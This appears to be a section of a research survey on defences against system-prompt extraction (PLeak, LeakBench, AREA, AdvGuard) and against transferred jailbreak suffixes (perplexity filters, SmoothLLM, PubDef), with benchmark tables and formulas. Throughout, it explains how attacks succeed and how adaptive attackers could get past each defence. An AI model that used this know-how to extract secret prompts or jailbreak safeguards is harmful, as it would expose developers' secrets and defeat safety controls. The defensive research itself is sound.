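Refusal could matter for newer models that decline to reveal their system prompts, but the relevant direction might differ from the one Ball and colleagues measured using requests for harmful content. Shared representations are a more natural explanation for why leaking queries transfer, since different models may represent a request to repeat earlier text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested only jailbreaks, so a test on leaking would have to check whether the same query extracts prompts from both models in a pair more often when the two are more similar.

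## Defences for secret system prompts

Hui and colleagues tested the PLeak attack against two simple changes to the system prompt. Adding an instruction to ignore requests for the prompt had little effect, and PLeak still recovered 90.6% of the SIQA prompts in full by substring match. Putting the prompt in quotation marks cut the rate to 48.5%.

They attribute the difference to how PLeak works. Its queries make a model copy the text before them, so an added instruction is more text to copy. Quotation marks create a mismatch because none of the shadow prompts used in the search had them. This fits the earlier results, in which the layout of the shadow prompts mattered more than their topic.

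Quotation marks may also make a prompt harder to copy in general, so mismatch may not be the whole reason for the drop. The stronger set of hand-written queries recovered 24.4% of the prompts with the added instruction and only 2.9% with quotation marks. Nobody had optimised those queries on shadow prompts, yet they lost a larger share of their success than PLeak did. An attacker could test this explanation by putting quotation marks around the shadow prompts and repeating the search. If PLeak's rate returned to about 90%, the defence would work only against attackers who did not expect it. Hui and colleagues report no such test. They also don't name the model in this experiment, which makes the size of both effects uncertain, because PLeak's rate on SIQA prompts without a defence ranged from 68.9% to 99.7% across five models.

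A developer can also filter replies by removing sentences that match the system prompt. This roughly halved PLeak's success on Poe, to 34%, but the filter can miss replies that convey the same content in another form. Nayan and colleagues tested a similar filter on four open models. It cut PLeak's substring-match rate from 74–97% to 9–29%, but the replies still resembled the secret prompt, with an average semantic similarity of 0.41 to 0.61. Repeating protective instructions before and after the user's message was less effective, and PLeak still succeeded 48–91% of the time.

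### Leakage and usefulness

Yang and colleagues score defences on both leakage and usefulness in the LeakBench benchmark, because removing the system prompt would stop every leak but break the application. LeakBench has 50 system prompts from public collections, about 100 ordinary queries for each prompt, and 200 attack queries for each of three open models. The attack queries come from security forums, earlier papers on hand-written attacks, and the set that Hui and colleagues released with PLeak.

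GPT-4.1 compared each reply to an attack with the true system prompt and rated their similarity from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning a larger leak. It also rated the usefulness of replies to ordinary queries from 1 to 10, based on how well they answered the user and followed the developer's instructions.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B: leak | Llama 2 7B: useful | Llama 3.1 8B: leak | Llama 3.1 8B: useful | Mistral 7B: leak | Mistral 7B: useful |
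|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 | 5.76 | 6.64 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 | 7.11 | 6.20 | 7.21 | 5.25 | 6.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 3.99 | 5.85 | 5.57 | 2.53 | 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 | – | – |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 | 1.95 | 4.13 |

A GPT-4.1-written instruction not to leak the system prompt kept the applications useful but protected their prompts poorly. A decoy, which places an easily extracted false prompt beside the real one, did about as well. It is unclear how much either defence helped, because the results include no scores for unprotected prompts under the same attacks. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 with different queries, unprotected prompts had leak scores between 6.09 and 7.54.

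The leak scores are averages over all the attack queries, but an attacker needs only one good reply. If every reply either leaks the whole prompt and scores 10 or leaks nothing and scores 1, SysVec's average of 1.11 on Llama 3.1 means that 1.2% of the queries succeed, or two or three of the 200. Slight resemblances in many replies could produce the same average and would be much less serious. Yang and colleagues do not report how many prompts withstood all 200 queries, which would help distinguish the two cases.

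### Testing each reply

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) treats leakage as a statistical question of whether a reply looks more like one written with the system prompt or without it. It gives each reply a score $M$, the negative of the usual loss, computed with the system prompt and the query in the model's input. A reply that copies the prompt scores close to 0 because the model gives each next token a high probability. A reply unrelated to the prompt usually scores lower.

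Before deployment, the provider collects scores for two groups of replies. Replies written with the system prompt stand for leaks, and replies written without it stand for safe replies. When a new reply arrives, the software works out how common its score is in each group and takes the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{\text{with}}(M)}{g_{\text{without}}(M)}.$$

The test flags the reply as a leak unless $\Lambda$ falls below a cut-off. The provider sets the cut-off by choosing what share of leaks the test may miss. The main experiments used 5%.

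This can produce many false positives (safe replies flagged as leaks). Suppose the scores average −0.4 with the prompt and −1.0 without it, and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. To miss only 5% of leaks, the test has to flag every reply that scores above −0.73, including 9% of the safe ones. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the cut-off drops to −1.06 and the test flags 56% of the safe replies.

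Yang and colleagues attribute PromptKeeper's low usefulness scores to the open-ended tasks in LeakBench's prompts. The method works best when harmless replies have similar likelihoods, but those likelihoods vary widely for open-ended tasks.

The definition of a leak probably adds to the problem. If the recipe site's prompt asks for metric quantities, a reply in grams depends on the prompt and so counts as a leak. Taken literally, the 5% setting means the test flags 95% of the replies that count as leaks, however useful they are. Jiang and colleagues are this strict because an attacker can reconstruct much of a prompt from answers to innocent questions, such as how the chatbot can help.

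When PromptKeeper flags a reply, it generates a new one with a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. It does this so that a blocked leak looks like an ordinary answer. A refusal could reveal information, because an attacker could ask the model to repeat a guess at the prompt, and a refusal would suggest that the guess was close. However, each false positive gives a legitimate user of the recipe site a general answer, generated without the developer's instructions.

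The evidence on how well PromptKeeper stops leaks is mixed. On Llama 3.1 its leak score was hardly better than the added instruction's, so the test must have missed far more than 5% of the leaks. But Nayan and colleagues found that it cut PLeak's substring-match rate to 1% or less on all four of their models, including Llama 3.2. Substring matching ignores paraphrases, although semantic similarity was also low, at 0.22 or less. They did not measure usefulness in that comparison, so a defence that replaced every reply would have scored just as well.

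### Replacing the text with vectors

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the text that an attacker wants to copy. PromptObfuscation replaces the system prompt with a soft prompt made of vectors instead of tokens. SysVec adds vectors to the model's intermediate layers. In both cases, the defender optimises the vectors so that the model behaves as it did with the written prompt.

Both had leak scores close to the minimum, but their usefulness scores were between 3.98 and 5.34. Yang and colleagues blame the limited set of examples used to fit the vectors. The vectors reproduce the prompt's effect on practice queries but may lose it on other queries. If the recipe site's prompt forbids raw eggs for pregnant users and no practice query mentions pregnancy, the optimisation does little to preserve that rule.

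The LeakBench results may exaggerate this loss. Yang and colleagues fitted PromptObfuscation's vectors using TruthfulQA, a set of general questions. Queries suited to each application might have preserved more of that application's behaviour. In their tests on three agents, PromptObfuscation worked well for one that mainly had to maintain a persona, but less well for one with many rules and one that had to consult a knowledge base.

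Fitting the vectors took 12 to 39 minutes per system prompt on a high-end graphics processor, and developers would presumably have to repeat this each time they edited the prompt. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues also investigated why instructions not to leak so often fail. They measured the average attention that the reply's tokens gave to each token of the defensive instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, and to each token of the attacker's query, $A_{\text{adv}}$, and computed

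$$\text{defence attention ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}.$$

For each model, they combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 defensive instructions into 200,000 cases. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even at the first token of the reply. They call this shift towards the attacker's query "attention drift".

Attention weights come from raw scores, which the model exponentiates and rescales so that they add up to 1. Most of the raw scores were negative and contributed little. The attacker's tokens had slightly more non-negative scores, and those scores were slightly higher. Yang and colleagues argue that exponentiation turns this small advantage into a large one. If the query has $n_A$ tokens and the instruction has $n_D$, they approximate the ratio of total attention as

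$$\frac{P_A}{P_D} \approx \frac{n_A\,\rho_A}{n_D\,\rho_D}\; e^{\mu_A - \mu_D},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of tokens with non-negative scores and $\mu$ is the mean of those scores.

Yang and colleagues' averages give the query only a modest advantage in this formula. On Llama 2, the shares were 1.54% for the query and 1.39% for the instruction, and the means were 0.335 and 0.242. With equal numbers of tokens, the query gets about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction on Llama 2 and about 1.6 times as much on Mistral. Neither ratio explains why the instruction received almost no attention in the successful attack they show as an example, although averages can hide large differences between cases.

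The correlation also doesn't show that low attention to the instruction causes an attack to succeed, because the low attention may reflect what the model is already about to do. A model that is about to comply will draw on the attacker's request, and one that is about to refuse will draw on the instruction to refuse.

Their defence, Attention Re-Anchoring (AREA), provides a more direct test. It keeps the written system prompt and adds a defensive instruction that includes a fixed refusal sentence. After this instruction come eight vectors, which the defender optimises to minimise

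$$\lambda_t L_{\text{attention}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda_u L_{\text{usefulness}}.$$

The attention term is $-\ln(A_{\text{def}}/A_{\text{user}})$, where $A_{\text{user}}$ is the average attention on the user's query. It falls as the first token of the reply attends more to the instruction relative to the query. The refusal term falls as the fixed sentence becomes a more likely answer to 20 sample attacks. The usefulness term measures how much the model's predictions on ordinary questions differ from those of the unprotected application. The $\lambda$ weights set the balance between these terms.

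AREA's leak scores were 1.57 on Llama 2, 1.40 on Llama 3.1 and 2.06 on Mistral. If each query leaked either the whole prompt or nothing, the Llama 3.1 score would mean about nine successful queries out of 200 for each prompt. AREA's usefulness scores on the same three models were 6.53, 7.13 and 6.27, less than a point below those of the added instruction alone. SysVec leaked slightly less on all three models but was much less useful. Yang and colleagues rank AREA first on a combined score that gives equal weight to secrecy and usefulness. A developer who values secrecy more might reasonably choose SysVec.

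On Llama 3.1, leakage rose when the researchers removed the attention term and rose slightly more when they removed the refusal term. Steering attention therefore seems to help, but AREA depends at least as much on making a fixed refusal more likely. Random vectors in the same position gave almost no protection.

### Attackers who prepare for the defence

The PLeak queries in LeakBench are fixed strings that Hui and colleagues optimised on shadow prompts without these defences. A low leak score on these queries could mean that a defence stops copying, or only that it has widened the data gap, as quotation marks may have done. A stronger attacker would apply the defence to every shadow prompt and run the search again.

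Yang and colleagues came closest to this in a test on Llama 3.1. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights and knew how AREA worked, and they used GCG to optimise a 20-token suffix for each leaking query. AREA's leak score rose from 1.40 under the ordinary attacks to 2.39, compared with 8.02 for GCG against unprotected prompts.

This is good evidence for AREA, but the attack could have been stronger. The search apparently used one shadow prompt at a time, whereas PLeak did much better with eight shadow prompts than with two. The test also used GCG with its default settings, and PLeak outperformed an adapted GCG in the original experiments. AREA takes about nine minutes to set up for each prompt, so an attacker could protect 16 shadow prompts in about two and a half hours and then optimise a query on all of them. Yang and colleagues report no such attack.

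In another test, a language model spent 100 rounds rewriting queries meant to extract system prompts. It optimised them on ten visible prompts, and the researchers then tried the best queries on ten others. The queries extracted nearly everything from the first ten prompts, but much less from the new ones when AREA protected them. It is unclear from the description whether AREA also protected the first ten. If it did, the search defeated AREA there and only the transfer to new prompts failed; otherwise, the queries were never optimised against the defence.

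In a further test, the attacker could see the target's replies but not its system prompts. A language model judged which replies looked like leaks, and leakage under AREA rose only slightly over the rounds. When the researchers used the true prompts to pick the best of the same candidates, semantic similarity reached 0.67 after about 450 queries, almost the same as the 0.68 average for the added instruction alone on the main benchmark.

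A real attacker couldn't select replies this way, and most of the leaks were paraphrases or summaries. But the attacker would still have received those replies, and a good summary might be enough for the recipe site's competitor. Lowering the weight on usefulness restored some of AREA's protection.

### Detecting leaking queries across a conversation

An attacker who searches for adversarial inputs on the target itself has to send many related queries. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, looks for this pattern. A classifier first checks each query separately and can block it immediately. The software also links each new query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rewording produces a growing cluster.

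Once a cluster contains 30 queries, AdvGuard adds up the similarities along its links and checks whether the total is unusually high. If it is, a small neural network uses the pattern of links to distinguish extraction from ordinary work, such as repeatedly editing a text. If the network classifies the cluster as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

In tests with one attack query for every nine ordinary ones, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary queries. With AdvGuard in place, PLeak's substring-match rate was 1% or 2% on the four open models. Attacks probably make up far less than a tenth of the queries most applications receive. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary queries will raise about ten false alarms for each real attack.

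The tests also favoured AdvGuard because the target received every candidate query from the search. An attacker with a shadow model tests the candidates offline, and Hui and colleagues sent only four queries to each application on Poe. With so few queries, the cluster never reaches 30, so only the classifier can stop the attack.

On its own, the classifier caught at least 95% of the attack queries in five tests, but only 69% when the researchers mixed attacks into three collections of conversations. Other kinds of detector may do worse. DataSentinel, built to detect prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's attack queries, because a request to repeat earlier text may not redirect the model. Screening for meaningless text would also miss prompt-leaking queries written in ordinary English.

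### Keeping credentials out of the prompt

Developers should keep anything dangerous to reveal out of the system prompt, because every defence here may fail against a well-prepared attacker. Yang and colleagues surveyed deployed applications and found access secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. These included API keys, which work like passwords for online services. The prompt of one popular travel planner contained the key to a mapping service, and anyone who extracted it could have used the service on the developer's account.

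The developer can keep such a key out of the prompt by storing it in the application's software, which adds it whenever the model requests a route. An attacker might still misuse the route planner through the model, but no query can make the model copy a key that is not in its input. A developer can also revoke a leaked key, as this developer did after Yang and colleagues reported the problem.

Developers can usually also remove personal details, which appeared in 2.9% of the leaked prompts. They can't remove the instructions that define the application, because the model has to read them to follow them. Every leaked prompt revealed some of these instructions.

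## Defences against transferred suffixes

An attacker who relies on transfer sends a finished string, so the developer has three ways to stop it. Software can detect the string before the model reads it, or alter the message so that the string no longer works. The developer can also train the model to resist such strings.

Each of these defences can stop strings optimised on another model from working without making the target robust. The target is robust only if strings optimised against it directly, with the defence in place, also fail. This matters because an attacker can often repeat the search with the defence included, as with the defences for system prompts.

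### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how unlikely a text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6. If it gives every token a probability of one in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

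Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests and measured the perplexity of the resulting 1,407 prompts with GPT-2, a small, older model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A perplexity filter uses only the prompt's text, so it works equally well whichever model the attacker targets.

Ordinary text can also have high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for the same sentence with "goodd". That single typo would put the sentence above the cut-off of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. They found high scores among short phrases, program code, mathematics and text in other languages, and some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

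Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were mostly short, while a prompt with a suffix is long because it also contains a complete request. The classifier caught 355 of 359 optimised suffixes in the test set. Its reported accuracy scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, but these came from the same seven collections as the training prompts, so real traffic could easily produce more. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of normal text.

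Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also checked perplexity in windows of ten tokens, because averaging over a long request can mask the high perplexity of a short suffix. If a 100-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of about 56, but a window inside the suffix still has a perplexity of 10,000. The whole-message and windowed filters each caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts on each of five open models.

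On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. At the windowed filter's rate, a user who sent 20 ordinary messages would have an 84% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming false alarms are independent. Jain and colleagues call this false-alarm rate untenable for a filter that rejects messages, and suggest passing flagged messages to other defences.

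Adding perplexity to the attacker's loss got nearly all the resulting suffixes past the plain filter, but only about 20% past the windowed one, and the suffixes lost most of their strength. Shortening the suffixes to ten tokens helped the attacker. The short suffixes succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% passed the windowed filter, so about 17% would both pass and succeed if the two were independent.

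Jain and colleagues wrote that better search methods might change this. By 2025, a revision of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) described low perplexity as a constraint that attacks must satisfy in practice, and listed several methods that already enforce it. A filter's success against GCG strings is therefore little evidence of how well it works against newer attacks. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses a harder test that controls the perplexity of the harmless prompts, so that a detector gains less from flagging any unusual text.

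### Disagreement between classifiers

Many services screen messages with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a way to detect attacks on the classifier itself. A suffix optimised to fool one classifier often fails to fool another, so a large difference between their scores is a warning sign.

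The researchers attacked a classifier based on the DeBERTa model and compared its scores with those of Llama Guard. The comparison flagged 37 of 49 prompts with optimised suffixes (75.5%), but only six of 49 with random suffixes of the same length (12.2%), so gibberish alone does not explain the detections. The 12.2% is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary users, who seldom send random tokens.

Pairs of classifiers that did not include the attacked one showed no significant difference between optimised and random suffixes. The detector works because the attack fails to transfer from one classifier to the other. It would miss a suffix that fooled both, so it is least effective against highly transferable suffixes.

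### Paraphrasing and retokenising

Software can also rewrite every message before the target reads it. Jain and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt, expecting it to keep the meaning of the request and lose the exact tokens of the suffix. They had optimised the suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Target | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
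|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the effect of the suffix on the two source models. Alpaca was the only target in this test that the attacker had not optimised on, but it complied with 95% of the requests even without the suffix, so its results show almost nothing about transferred suffixes. The same problem affects Falcon, another of the five models in the filter test, which complied with 78% of the requests without the suffix and 70% with it.

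Paraphrasing prompts with ChatGPT lowered quality scores on ordinary prompts by roughly 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Attackers can also target the paraphraser. With access to the weights of a different paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it output a ten-token adversarial string exactly. An attacker who doesn't know which paraphraser the service uses would find this harder.

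Retokenisation is a milder change that keeps every character but splits the text into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Models can usually still read the result, because their training data contain many misspelled and broken words. At the setting that worked best, the suffix's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Requests without the suffix succeeded slightly more often, rising from 6% to 11% on Vicuna, so the unusual tokens also weakened the model's refusals. Vicuna's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 54.4% to 47.6%.

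Retokenisation may protect least against the suffixes that transfer most widely, because a suffix that transfers to a model with a different vocabulary still works when its text is split into different tokens. PLeak's queries, for example, transferred between GPT-J and Falcon. Jain and colleagues did not test whether retokenisation is less effective against such suffixes.

### SmoothLLM's vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-step defence and found that changing a small share of a GCG suffix's characters usually cut its success rate by at least half.

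1. The software makes $N$ copies of the message and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. It alters the whole message because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
2. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not.
3. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, the software returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the other replies.

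The chance that a suffix survives can be calculated under a simplifying assumption, which is that it works until $k$ of its characters have changed and then always fails. Suppose the message has $m$ characters, of which $m_S$ belong to the suffix, and the software picks $M = \lfloor qm \rfloor$ positions at random. The probability that exactly $i$ of these fall inside the suffix is

$$h(i) = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i} \bigg/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

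The software replaces each chosen character with a random one from an alphabet of $v$ characters, which happens to match the original with probability $1/v$. The suffix still works in one copy if fewer than $k$ characters really change, which has probability

$$s = \sum_{i} h(i) \sum_{\ell=0}^{\min(i,\,k-1)} \binom{i}{\ell}\Big(1-\frac{1}{v}\Big)^{\ell}\Big(\frac{1}{v}\Big)^{i-\ell}.$$

The copies are independent, so the suffix wins the vote with probability

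$$\sum_{t > N/2} \binom{N}{t}\, s^{t}(1-s)^{N-t}.$$

(The published formula has $\binom{M}{i}$ where $\binom{m_S}{i}$ belongs, and as printed its probabilities do not add up to 1.)

For suffixes optimised on Llama 2, the average message had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. With an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies, the formulas give these chances of survival, in per cent:

| Changes needed to break the suffix ($k$) | One copy, 5% altered | Vote, 5% altered | One copy, 10% altered | Vote, 10% altered |
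|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 34.4 | 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| 8 | 99.1 | above 99.99 | 20.5 | 0.7 |

Voting across the copies makes a suffix less likely to succeed if it survives in fewer than half of them on average, and usually makes it more likely to succeed if it survives in more than half. When the software alters 5% of the characters, it changes at most eight, so a suffix that tolerates seven changes is almost certain to get through.

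Real suffixes do not always fail after a fixed number of changes, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes that assumption by letting a share $\varepsilon$ of the copies succeed even after $k$ changes. With $k = 5$, 10% of characters altered and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a suffix's chance of surviving in one copy rises from 0.8% to about 11%, but its chance of winning the vote is still only about 0.02%. The result is a guarantee only if the developer knows $k$ and $\varepsilon$ for the attacker's suffix, but they can measure these only on suffixes already seen.

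Robey and colleagues compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter against GCG and against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary English. The GCG suffixes for the two OpenAI models must have been transferred, since GCG needs a model's weights. Success rates are in per cent:

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
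| GCG, perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR, no defence | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

Both defences stopped nearly all the suffixes that transferred to GPT-3.5. They were much less effective against PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, because PAIR's prompts are in readable English, which has low perplexity and keeps its meaning after a few typos.

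SmoothLLM makes the model answer ten altered copies of each message, and the alterations make the text harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.1% when SmoothLLM replaced 5% of the characters in each copy. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this an unfavourable trade-off and proposes alterations that preserve the meaning.

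Robey and colleagues also report a variant that doesn't reduce performance on one test of ordinary instructions. In this variant, the model answers the unaltered message unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. Taken literally, this rule would also let the model answer the original attack when the altered copies failed to produce a jailbreak, so the description probably leaves out a step.

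### PubDef and the choice of public model

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains the target itself to resist attackers who optimise images on public classifiers but can't train a model of their own or send the target many queries. It treats the contest as a game in which the attacker chooses a public model and an attack algorithm, the defender chooses a classifier, and the defender's payoff is the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

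In a small version of the game, the defender trains four classifiers, each on attacks from one of four public models, and picks among them at random. If both sides choose their odds optimally, the average accuracy is 73.0%. The defender does better by training a single classifier on all four sources, which removes the need to guess what the attacker will use. That classifier's accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the source of the attack. Its training minimises

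$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \sum_{i} \pi_i\, L\big(f(x_i), y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $x_i$ the image altered by the $i$-th attack and $\pi_i$ the weight on that attack.

Training on every public model would take a lot of compute, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a few representative ones. They found that how a model was trained mattered more than its architecture, and sorted the public models into four groups: ordinary training, training against corrupted images, and training against each of two kinds of adversarial change. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they used one model from each group. Leaving out the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while using all 24 public models instead of these four raised it by only about one point.

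They then tested the defence against 264 attacks, made with 11 algorithms on 24 public models, and reported accuracy under the most successful one. The comparison is with adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly computes attacks on the model being trained and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Adversarial training: ordinary images | Adversarial training: under attack | PubDef: ordinary images | PubDef: under attack |
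|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 36.2 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

Undefended classifiers scored 0% under attack on all three datasets. On ordinary images they scored 96.3%, 81.5% and 80.4%, so PubDef lowered accuracy on those images by at most about five percentage points, and by much less on CIFAR-10. PubDef also resisted attacks that used sources and algorithms absent from its training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the most effective of the others. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

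PubDef defends against transferred attacks but does not make the target robust to attacks in general. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker had its weights. An attack that sent the CIFAR-10 classifier 1,000 queries for each image reduced accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but cut accuracy on ordinary images to 88.9%. PubDef also assumes that no attacker will train a private shadow model on the target's answers, although Papernot and colleagues did this against MetaMind. All the tests limited how much each pixel could change, so they do not cover other kinds of alteration.

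### Training language models

A direct counterpart for chatbots would train the model to refuse requests that carry suffixes optimised on a few varied public models. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to make the suffixes. An attack on an image takes a few gradient steps, while Robey and colleagues needed about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to make one GCG suffix. PubDef's approach could reduce this time, since a developer can generate transferred attacks once and reuse them in later training runs.

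Jain and colleagues avoided the computation needed to optimise suffixes for training by using harmful prompts written by people, mixed into ordinary instructions. This did not work. The best version still complied with 95% of harmful requests that had a suffix, and with 89% of those without one, down from 95%. The training prompts contained no optimised suffixes, so the result doesn't show what training on suffixes would achieve.

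The defensive fine-tuning in *Snare* blocked suffixes from the original public model and also made the defended model a poorer shadow model. Suffixes optimised on the defended Llama 3 8B were less successful on other models, by an average of 12.75% on open targets and 4.33% on closed ones. An attacker could avoid this small loss by downloading the original Llama 3.

### Tests that overstate a defence

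A low attack success rate with a defence is weak evidence that the defence works if the rate was already low without it. In the comparison above, transferred GCG suffixes worked on GPT-4 only 1% of the time with no defence. In another table with the same SmoothLLM settings, the rate with the defence is 3%, so differences of this size are probably noise. The problem is just as severe on newer models such as GPT-5, where the injections that Hofer and colleagues transferred failed so often that a defence would have had almost nothing to stop.

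Adaptive tests can also be too weak. Robey and colleagues could not run GCG directly on SmoothLLM, because its random changes and vote provide no gradient. They instead optimised suffixes on a simplified version that alters tokens rather than characters, then tested them on SmoothLLM, where they did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This was a transfer attack, so it may have failed because SmoothLLM is robust or because the simplified version was too different from it.

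Defences have often looked stronger than they were when tested only on strings that weren't designed to bypass them. Adaptive evaluations in 2025 broke most of the published defences they tested, including many whose originally reported attack success rates were close to zero.
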